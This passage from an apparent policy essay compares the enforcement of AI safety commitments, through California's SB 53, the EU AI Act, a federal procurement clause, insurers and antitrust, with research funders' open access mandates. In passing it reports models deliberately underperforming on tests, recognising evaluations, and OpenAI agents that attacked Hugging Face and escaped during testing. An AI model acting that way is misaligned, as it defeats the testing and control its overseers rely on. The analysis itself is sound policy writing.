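| Curability | An author can still deposit a late paper | Companies can fix late paperwork but not all harm | Few checks before release |
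| Size of the sanction | 10% of a grant at Wellcome | None | Tiny in California, large in the EU |
| Cost of complying | Minutes per paper, sometimes a fee | Possibly a loss of market position | Similar duties for competitors, which reduces the disadvantage |

### Whose conduct the promise restricts

The Berlin signatories promised to encourage other people to make their work open access. When some signatories later required deposit, researchers had to do most of the work. A funder may spend money on running its policy, as NIH and Wellcome did, but it doesn't have to deposit anything itself, and it has no customers to lose to a more lenient funder.

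An AI developer that tightens a promise restricts itself. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the September accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies deciding how strict the text should be would also have to comply with it, so, unlike research funders, they had a reason to prefer loose wording.

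Developers are closer to a funder's position when they set rules for their customers, because they can cut off anyone who breaks those rules. But doing so loses them income, since customers pay the developer, whereas a funder pays its grantees. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were violating its usage policies, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), an article on the company's prospectus for a stock market listing. That would be around $2 billion of its revenue for the first nine months of the year.

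SB 53 gives a government only part of the funder's role, because each developer writes the framework it must follow. A researcher with the same freedom could choose a ten-year embargo and still comply. The EU's AI Act is closer to a grant condition, since the Act itself requires developers to evaluate their models and reduce serious risks.

### Needing the next grant

A funder has the most power over researchers when they want something from it. NIH checked for missing papers when researchers sent in progress reports and applications, which they had to do anyway, and universities like Liège checked when considering researchers for promotion.

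Funders can also punish a breach by doing nothing. Wellcome didn't pay the last part of a grant, and the researcher then had to act to get the money. Under SB 53, inaction favours the developer, because California's Attorney General has to collect evidence, file a suit and persuade a court before the company loses any money. Wellcome withheld payment 111 times in about two years, while SB 53 had produced no reported fine after 11 months. Missing papers are more common and easier to prove than breaches of safety frameworks, so the numbers exaggerate the difference, but they show how easily Wellcome could act.

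AI developers do depend on other organisations. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Nolan, and nearly half of its revenue came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Those companies could in principle insist on safety conditions, but neither the White House accord nor the state laws rely on them for enforcement. The government that received the developers' promises in September has no routine payment to withhold if the developers break those promises.

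In the new laws, the closest equivalent to a grant condition is the EU's power to restrict a model's access to the European market. That power would be harder to use, because officials would often be taking away a product that people already relied on, while a funder can refuse a grant before anyone has hired staff with the money.

### What outsiders can count

Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues could measure deposits from outside the institutions by checking an index of published articles against each institution's repository. Anyone who doubted the results could have repeated the search. This method requires a list of the articles that should have been deposited and a public repository to search.

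Safety testing offers neither. Outsiders have no list of the tests a developer should have run, or even of the models it uses internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside auditing of AI developers, expects public information to become less adequate over time. Developers may keep some dangerous systems for their own staff or selected customers, and they already withhold details that could help criminals get around safeguards. Systems are also likely to become more complex, so their outputs will reveal less about how they work. A model might also deliberately perform badly on a test.

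Checking a repository does not change which papers it holds, but if a model can hide its abilities during testing, even an honest developer may not know whether it has kept its safety commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) contrasts AI testing with nuclear inspection, where inspectors can count centrifuges. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can't prove that the model lacks one. Rost cites research in which models recognized evaluations with up to 80 percent accuracy.

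Rost rates the voluntary commitments as "failing" on four of six criteria for legitimate authority, including accountability. The ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost acknowledges that they don't show whether the commitments do badly because nobody can reliably judge such capable systems or because companies designed weak arrangements. A legislature could fix the arrangements, but passing a law wouldn't create a reliable way to judge the systems.

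SB 53 lets outsiders check that a framework and a report on each new model exist, but it limits what they can learn by allowing developers to redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers must describe and justify each redaction and keep the redacted information for five years.

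Developers send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use, and the public can't obtain them through California's public records law. According to the California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill removed these risk assessments from public disclosure. From January 2027 the state will publish a yearly report on safety incidents, but only with anonymised and combined information. Some secrecy is sensible, but it means only a few officials can check compliance, whereas any researcher with a search program could check it for open access.

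### Who hires the checker

NIH and Wellcome checked their own grantees. They may have wanted to report high compliance, but a researcher could neither pay them to overlook a missing paper nor switch to a more lenient checker.

Under the White House accord, each company chooses and pays its own auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes how commercial pressure can force a company's own safety team to narrow its work or approve a model early to meet a release date. An outside auditor who hopes to keep the contract could feel some of the same pressure. Altiorem's summary, *Frontier AI auditing*, highlights the paper's use of the Boeing 737 MAX's failures as a warning about letting manufacturers certify their own work.

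An audit can be useful even when the company pays for it. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances, but those accountants apply standards that their clients didn't write. An AI auditor would need similar standards, as well as access to information that isn't public. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors accept more of what the company tells them, while at the highest they try to rule out deliberate deception. The accord doesn't specify how deeply auditors must look, so two companies could both truthfully say they had passed an audit even if one had only answered a questionnaire.

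Government institutes in Britain and the United States have found safety problems in AI models before release, and the developers then fixed them. But the British institute can't demand access to a model or stop its release, as Rost points out, so it depends on the companies' cooperation. Funders don't depend on their grantees' cooperation in this way.

California's abandoned audit requirement would not have started until 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Illinois plans to start its requirement in 2028. The EU's AI Office can evaluate models itself, so it doesn't have to rely on auditors, but its staff is small and may not be able to keep up.

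### Late papers and released models

Depositing a paper six months late delays readers' access, but the paper still ends up in the repository. Wellcome therefore got the result it wanted by withholding payments.

AI companies can repair some breaches just as easily. A company that fails to hire an auditor in December can hire one in February. But it can't always repair the effects of releasing a dangerous model. Nobody can recall every copy of published weights. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but that won't undo an attack someone has already carried out with the model's help. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026).

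The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, a thousandth of the $1 billion in damage that can make an incident catastrophic under the law. Victims could presumably sue the company for more. Still, no payment can undo a mass-casualty attack, whereas a funder that withholds a grant payment can still get the researcher to make the paper open access.

Permanent harm therefore calls for checks before release. Rost writes that in the United States, makers of medical devices must show evidence of safety and effectiveness before selling them, and the regulator can order a recall. SB 53 requires less of AI developers. They may publish a safety report "before, or concurrently with" a model's release, so the public can gain access to the model on the same day that outsiders first read about its risks.

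Checking before release also delays harmless and useful models along with dangerous ones. Open access funders never faced that tradeoff, because they could let researchers publish whatever they liked and look for missing papers a year later.

### How large the penalties are

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, while Wellcome withheld 10 percent of a grant's transferable funds. To compare the two, we need to express the fine as a share of a developer's income.

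Anthropic's prospectus makes that possible:

1. The company earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.
2. It earned another $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The total for nine months is therefore $33.3 billion.
3. If the fourth quarter merely matches the third, revenue for the year will be $50.3 billion.
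4. One million dollars is about 0.002 percent of $50.3 billion.

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in the amount of California's penalty in less than eight minutes. Relative to the sum each is measured against, the Wellcome sanction is about 5,000 times larger than California's penalty, which in the same proportion would be £20 on a £1 million grant.

The next table uses the same revenue estimate for other penalties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, which tied fines to the cost of computing power. The example for that bill assumes a model that used $1 billion of computing power.

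| Sanction | Amount in the example | Share of Anthropic's estimated 2026 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, maximum for one violation | $1 million | 0.002% |
| SB 53, maximum before amendments | $10 million | 0.02% |
| Vetoed bill, first violation, 10% of computing cost | $100 million | 0.2% |
| Vetoed bill, later violation, 30% of computing cost | $300 million | 0.6% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover | about $1.5 billion | 3% |

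The comparison with Wellcome is unfair in one respect, because a grant is only part of a university's income, while the calculation for Anthropic uses the whole company's revenue. If Wellcome withheld £100,000 from a university with an income of £1 billion, the university would lose only 0.01 percent of its income. That is still five times the proportion for Anthropic, but far less than 5,000 times.

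Wellcome's sanction worked partly because the loss fell on one project, whose leader would notice it. The vetoed bill came closest to copying this, because it based the fine on the cost of computing rather than the company's total income. Its rate for a first violation was 10 percent, the same as Wellcome's.

A maximum fine of $1 million would be a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. At $500 million in revenue, the point above which SB 53's fines apply, it would be 0.2 percent. Fines for several violations could add up, and no court has yet had to decide how to count violations. But it would take about 5,000 maximum fines to cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue. California's law may still influence companies by exposing them to bad publicity, but the fine itself gives a large developer little reason to change its plans.

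### The price of keeping the promise

Complying with a deposit rule took little effort for most researchers. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, who favour mandates, say researchers nevertheless held back for three reasons, all of which they consider groundless. Researchers were unsure whether they had the legal right to deposit, feared that a journal might reject their paper, and expected a lot of work. A mandate could therefore succeed by getting researchers to do something that was easier than they expected.

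A developer that delays a model has better reasons to worry. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 1 percent, each day of delay would cost about $1.8 million in revenue at the third quarter's rate, more than the maximum SB 53 fine for one violation. Some of that revenue might only arrive later, and revenue isn't profit, but customers could also switch to a competitor permanently.

Competition already affects Anthropic's prices. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. It will presumably have to pay much of that whether or not its next model is ready, and a long pause would leave it with less income to do so.

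But developers can overstate the cost of caution. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026, and its revenue still grew by about 144 percent in the quarter that began that month. This shows that a company can hold back a powerful model and remain among the leaders. It doesn't show that delay costs little, because it is a single case in a booming market and nobody knows how much more Anthropic would have earned with a wider release.

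A law can impose similar costs for careful testing on competitors. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that if only some companies submit to audits, the responsible ones bear the expense while the least careful continue to expose the public to risk. Researchers had less of this problem because depositing a paper didn't help a rival get ahead.

### A few firms whose leaders want rules

Enforcing AI commitments has two advantages over enforcing open access. The first is that there are far fewer organisations to watch. NIH had to track about 80,000 papers a year from researchers across the country, whereas only six companies signed the September accord. A regulator could assign each company a team to learn how it works and notice when something changes. No funder could do that for every laboratory it supported.

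Each failure also matters more when there are few developers. When NIH reached 75 percent compliance, readers gained three-quarters of the papers, which were just as useful without the rest. If five of six AI developers handle a dangerous capability safely, the sixth may still cause a disaster. A compliance rate of 83 percent could therefore be terrible for AI safety, even though it would be excellent for a deposit mandate.

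The second advantage is that some AI company leaders are asking for rules. Dario Amodei has proposed letting the government block risky training runs, and OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after its agents hacked Hugging Face. Commercial publishers didn't generally campaign for NIH to end the embargo.

These requests are evidence that regulation is politically possible, but a company can support regulation in general and oppose a particular bill, as OpenAI did with the original SB 53. The companies' support also may not be enough, because the president has resisted calls for new safety rules, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

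Developers' employees may also provide some pressure. Anthropic told investors that many of its staff joined because of its safety mission, and that some might leave if they felt the company wasn't living up to its values. That risk gives the company a reason to live up to them, but employees can act only on what they know, and if they leave, fewer people who object may remain inside.

### Whether developers are more like publishers

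Grant-funded researchers may be the wrong comparison for AI developers. In several ways, developers look more like publishers, which, unlike researchers, have a commercial interest in keeping articles behind a paywall. Both publishers and developers are companies with lawyers and lobbyists, a few firms dominate each market, and stricter rules threaten their income. If publishers are the right comparison, the rise in deposits at NIH is weak evidence of how developers would behave, because NIH was making a small demand of people who mostly didn't mind.

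The objection is right about incentives, and publishers' behaviour supports it. Publishers tolerated early open access rules that left their business largely intact. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues cite a study of journals from the 100 largest publishers, in which 62 percent allowed authors to deposit their papers immediately and another 17 percent allowed it after an embargo of six or 12 months. When NIH removed the embargo in 2025, several large publishers introduced new charges or warned authors about their contracts. AI developers may likewise accept rules that resemble their existing practice and resist those that would delay a profitable model.

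Developers also differ from publishers. The leading publishers had operating margins above 30 percent, while Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. Publishers could also replace some subscription income with article fees. Developers might find a similar way to profit from safety if, as *Frontier AI Auditing* predicts, governments and large businesses come to prefer audited models. A strict audit would then be a selling point, but only if customers could tell it from a weak one.

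The most important difference is that funders mostly bypassed publishers. NIH set terms with authors before any publisher saw the manuscript, and an author could then deposit it without the publisher's help. A government can't bypass an AI developer so easily, because the developer holds the model, runs the tests and decides when to release it, and nobody else can do those things unless the developer gives them access.

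## Who could attach binding conditions to AI development

A developer controls its own model but needs chips, data centres, capital and customers to build and sell it. Suppliers, investors and customers could make safety a condition of doing business, as research funders made open access a condition of their grants. How well a condition works depends on how much the developer needs the party setting it, whether that party can check compliance and has a reason to insist on it, and whether the developer can go elsewhere.

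| Who sets the condition | How much the other side depends on it | Can it check? | Reason to insist | Can the other side go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, for comparison | Heavily | Yes, in grant reports | Strong | Rarely |
| Government buyers | A little, for income | Yes, for products they buy | Mixed | Yes, to private customers |
| Public grants and computing | Hardly at all | Yes, through reports | Fairly strong | Yes |
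| Chip and cloud suppliers | Very heavily | They can see how much computing a customer uses | Weak | Only slowly |
| Investors | Heavily | Mostly from what the company discloses | Mixed | Yes, while capital is plentiful |
| Insurers | Little, unless a law requires cover | Yes, if they demand audits | Strong | Yes, by going uninsured |

### What public buyers in the US require

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the US government, has written safety terms into a standard clause. It applies when the government buys chatbots, AI agents and other products built on large language models. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. Its main safety terms are:

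- The vendor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails.
- The government may run its own automated tests of the model, including tests for safety.
- The government may stop using the model at any time.
- If the government ends an order because of the vendor's failings, the vendor can owe the cost of removing the system, up to 25 percent of the order.

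The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) adds that a vendor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours and that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service.

This clause resembles a condition of funding. The government can check compliance itself, and it can punish a vendor by no longer buying from it, much as Wellcome withheld the last part of a grant. But the clause mainly requires vendors to report when they weaken guardrails, and it sets no minimum standard for those guardrails. If a developer removed a safeguard against helping with biological weapons, it would have to tell the contracting officer within a week. The officer could stop using the model, but the developer could keep selling it to everyone else.

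The clause also applies only to products the government buys. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were still being tested, so the clause presumably would not have covered their escape. GSA issued the clause as a departure from its own regulations, so it can easily rescind it, although it plans a formal rule later.

California also has considerable buying power. In March 2026 Governor Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which describes public procurement as "one of the most powerful tools" for shaping market behavior. It gave officials 120 days to recommend certifications in which vendors would explain their safeguards against harms such as illegal sexual images, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. The order doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control over a model, though its list is not exhaustive. Bloomberg Government's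 *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*, a commentary, argues that vendors can't afford to leave the state's market and would have to meet whatever standard it set.

That may overstate how hard the state will bargain. In June California agreed to make Anthropic's Claude available to all its agencies, and to cities and counties, at half the usual price per user. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026) also lists free training and technical help. The announcement mentions no conditions about frontier risks, though the contract may contain some. In September the governor asked for advice on putting independent evaluators inside developers' laboratories and on requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) treats both as possible changes to state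 law, which would apply to developers whether or not they sold anything to the state.

### When the buyer wants fewer restrictions

A buyer can also use its power to make a developer give up its own safeguards. The US military began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two sides then disagreed over how the military could use the model. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

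After the talks failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security on 27 February and 3 March 2026. They also told every federal agency to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the Pentagon's formal letter was narrower and, by its terms, applied the designation only to the department's purchases.

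Two courts have since reached different conclusions, partly because the government had used two separate legal powers. In August the California court found one designation unlawful, and the judge called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

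The appeals court's majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the defense secretary's job, and that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" (quoted in Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November.

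A reasonable argument for the Pentagon's side is that elected officials answer for military decisions and a company's executives do not, so a vendor should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. But the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. That reasoning is a problem for safety conditions because a developer needs some of that ability to keep its safety promises after it has delivered a model, for example to fix a safeguard that has stopped working.

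Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's business. The whole contract was worth about 0.4 percent of the company's estimated 2026 revenue of $50.3 billion. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, saying that one company faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. A ban on all business with defence contractors could have cost Anthropic far more, since many large companies do some defence work.

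The Pentagon depended on Anthropic as well. Until shortly before the dispute, the company supplied the only AI system that could run in the military's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). That gave Anthropic some bargaining power, but the Pentagon soon signed a deal with OpenAI instead, The Next Web (2026) reports. A developer that refuses a use can therefore lose the contract to a competitor without preventing the use.

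GSA nearly extended the Pentagon's demand to every vendor. The March draft of its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The law firm Baker Botts argued in *GSA's New AI Clause* that the clause turned the Pentagon's demand into a standard term. The draft would have overridden some safeguards but protected others, since it also required vendors to report weaker guardrails within seven days. GSA removed the licence and the ban on refusals in June, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

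Vendors also influenced the later drafts. Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir objected to parts of the June version, including its "unbiased AI principles" and its possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA then mostly dropped the principles and made exceptions for some open-source software.

California has taken steps to weaken the federal government's power. Under the March order, a state security officer reviews any new federal designation of a company as a supply-chain risk. If the officer considers the designation improper, the state helps its agencies keep buying from that company. This protects a developer that insists on its own limits, but it would also protect one that a future president blacklisted for poor safety, unless the officer agreed with the president.

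### Grants and public computing

Research grants are the closest match to what NIH could offer, and NIH has used them to enforce safety as well as open access. Under its *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, an institution that takes NIH money for genetic engineering must apply the agency's biosafety rules to all its work of that kind, including projects funded by others. A similar condition on AI grants could cover an institution's other AI work as well as the funded project.

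Research funders would have little leverage over AI developers because the developers are so large. NIH's entire annual budget has been a little under $50 billion in recent years, about what Anthropic alone is likely to earn in 2026. Any developer that disliked the terms of a research grant could decline it with little effect on its finances. The condition would mostly bind university researchers, few of whom can afford to train a frontier model.

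Publicly funded computing has the same weakness. A government could offer time on a large public machine in return for outside testing, and academics and small companies might accept. But Anthropic has already committed so much money to computing power that it would need a public machine only if it were enormous.

Governments may have more to offer when developers want to build data centres. The chief executives who signed the White House accord in September backed an expansion of data centres the same day. A government that helps with land, permits or electricity for a site could require outside testing in return, and could inspect the site to check whether the developer was complying. The developer could look for another state or country, but that would cause the delay it most wants to avoid.

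### Chips and cloud computing

Developers depend most on the companies that supply their computing power. A large training run is also hard to hide from the company whose machines it uses. Take SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations:

1. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice, or 4 × 10^14.
2. One chip would then need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 2.9 million days.
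3. With 30,000 such chips, the run would take about 96 days.

A cloud provider bills customers for those chips, so it knows roughly how much computing each one has used. It could require any customer above the threshold to show an auditor's report before renting more. It would have more trouble telling whether the chips were training a model or serving one, since serving a popular model can also occupy tens of thousands of them. It also can't tell from its billing records whether the developer tested its model properly.

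Suppliers have little reason to insist on safety. Nvidia sells more chips when developers train more models. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell computing power but also compete with their customers. A cloud company might welcome an excuse to slow a rival, but the rival would have good reason to suspect that motive behind any safety condition.

Nvidia and Google signed the White House accord, so they have already accepted that internal controls and an outside auditor are reasonable things to ask of a company. They could ask the same of their largest customers, though the accord doesn't require it. When GSA was drafting its clause, Nvidia argued for narrower duties on suppliers, writing that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That comment was about government contracts and doesn't settle how Nvidia would treat its own customers, but it doesn't suggest that Nvidia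 is eager to police them.

A developer would struggle to replace a main supplier in the middle of a training run. Over a few years it could move to another cloud company, buy different chips or build its own data centres, and Google designs its own chips. Long contracts also protect developers, because a supplier can't add a condition to an existing contract without the developer's agreement. The best time to set a condition is therefore before the next contract is signed, though several suppliers may then be competing for it.

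### Investors and the stock market

Before making a large investment, investors can ask for almost anything, including a seat on the board or the right to see safety reports, because developers need their money. Small shareholders who buy after a stock market listing can do little more than vote or sell, and most of what they know comes from the company.

US securities law makes that information more reliable than a blog post. A company that sells shares to the public must describe the material risks, and investors who lose money can sue if its registration statement was materially false or misleading. Anthropic's statements about its own safety therefore carry more legal weight when they appear in its prospectus. The prospectus's warnings about the limits of insurance and about staff leaving come from this disclosure requirement.

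But disclosure law requires a company only to be candid about a danger, not to avoid it. A developer that accurately told investors it planned to release a hazardous model without a safeguard would have met its duty to them, and the warning might even protect it from a later lawsuit.

Investors' losses are also limited. Someone with $1 million in a developer's shares can lose at most $1 million, whether an accident does $1 billion of damage or $100 billion. If the model succeeds, the shares could be worth several times as much. Investors therefore have a reason to want enough safety to avoid scandals and lawsuits, but less than the public would want. A fund that owns shares in thousands of companies is a partial exception, because an AI disaster would damage the rest of its holdings.

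### Insurers

Insurers have the best reason to insist on safety, because they pay when something goes wrong. A fire insurer can require a factory to install sprinklers and refuse the claim if the factory has none. An insurer of AI developers could similarly require an independent audit, charge a lower premium for a good result, and raise it after an incident. The developer would then have money at stake in the auditor's findings, which it does not under the White House accord.

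The method works best when insurers have seen many similar losses. They know how often factories burn down, but they have little experience of autonomous agents attacking other companies and none of an AI catastrophe. An insurer that can't estimate a risk may exclude it from the policy, and then has no reason to check for it. Anthropic's warning about the limits of insurance suggests that cover is likely to be inadequate for the greatest dangers.

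A developer can also go without insurance unless a customer or a law requires it. US nuclear power shows one way to address both problems. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, operators of large reactors must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, they all contribute to the excess, up to a limit. This gives each operator a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants. The same incentive would be useful in AI, where the least careful developer matters most. Creating it would require a statute, though, and Price-Anderson also caps the industry's total liability, which shifts part of the risk of the worst accidents back to the public.

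### Why companies can't align their rules as funders did

A supplier or developer that sets strict conditions would prefer its competitors to set the same ones. Research funders could align their rules through Plan S without reducing competition, because they weren't selling anything. AI companies sell competing products, and US antitrust law restricts what competitors can agree to.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

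They argue that an agreement to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce" harms consumers, who get less for their subscriptions. To win, they will have to show that the companies made an agreement. Four executives who publicly approve of the same idea may only share an opinion. But an agreement can break antitrust law without a signed contract, and courts can infer one from what rivals say and do.

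The companies had not commented on the suit when the Associated Press reported it the next day. Two of their leaders had already taken different positions on the legal risk. Amodei had asked the government to mediate discussions between laboratories or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman supported federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

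Both positions are defensible, depending on what the companies discuss. Sharing a method for detecting when a model is hiding its abilities doesn't restrict anyone's sales. An agreement to wait three months before training the next model looks much more like a limit on output, which is suspect under antitrust law even when the motive is good. Altman's confidence is better justified for the first kind of cooperation than for the second.

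The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption, and its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that they mostly opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption would let rivals do things that would otherwise be illegal, and they might use safety talks to protect their profits. Guidance is more cautious because it tells companies what regulators are likely to challenge and leaves the law unchanged. For the same reason, it protects companies less. Regulators can promise not to sue, but they can't stop private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who sued in September. Amodei's waiver would also leave companies open to private lawsuits unless Congress wrote it into law.

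The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, presents the case as pro-safety, saying that "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies are the wrong way to control AI. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. If a government sets the rule, competitors can all obey it without making an agreement with each other.

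Amazon, Google and Microsoft would face the same legal risk if they jointly refused computing power to developers that failed an audit. Governments have more freedom to coordinate as buyers. GSA already sets one clause for many federal purchases. A state or an allied government could copy that clause's testing rights and seven-day notice into its own contracts, then add a minimum standard. Each government would keep control of its own terms, as funders do under Plan S, and a developer that rejected such terms would have fewer public customers.
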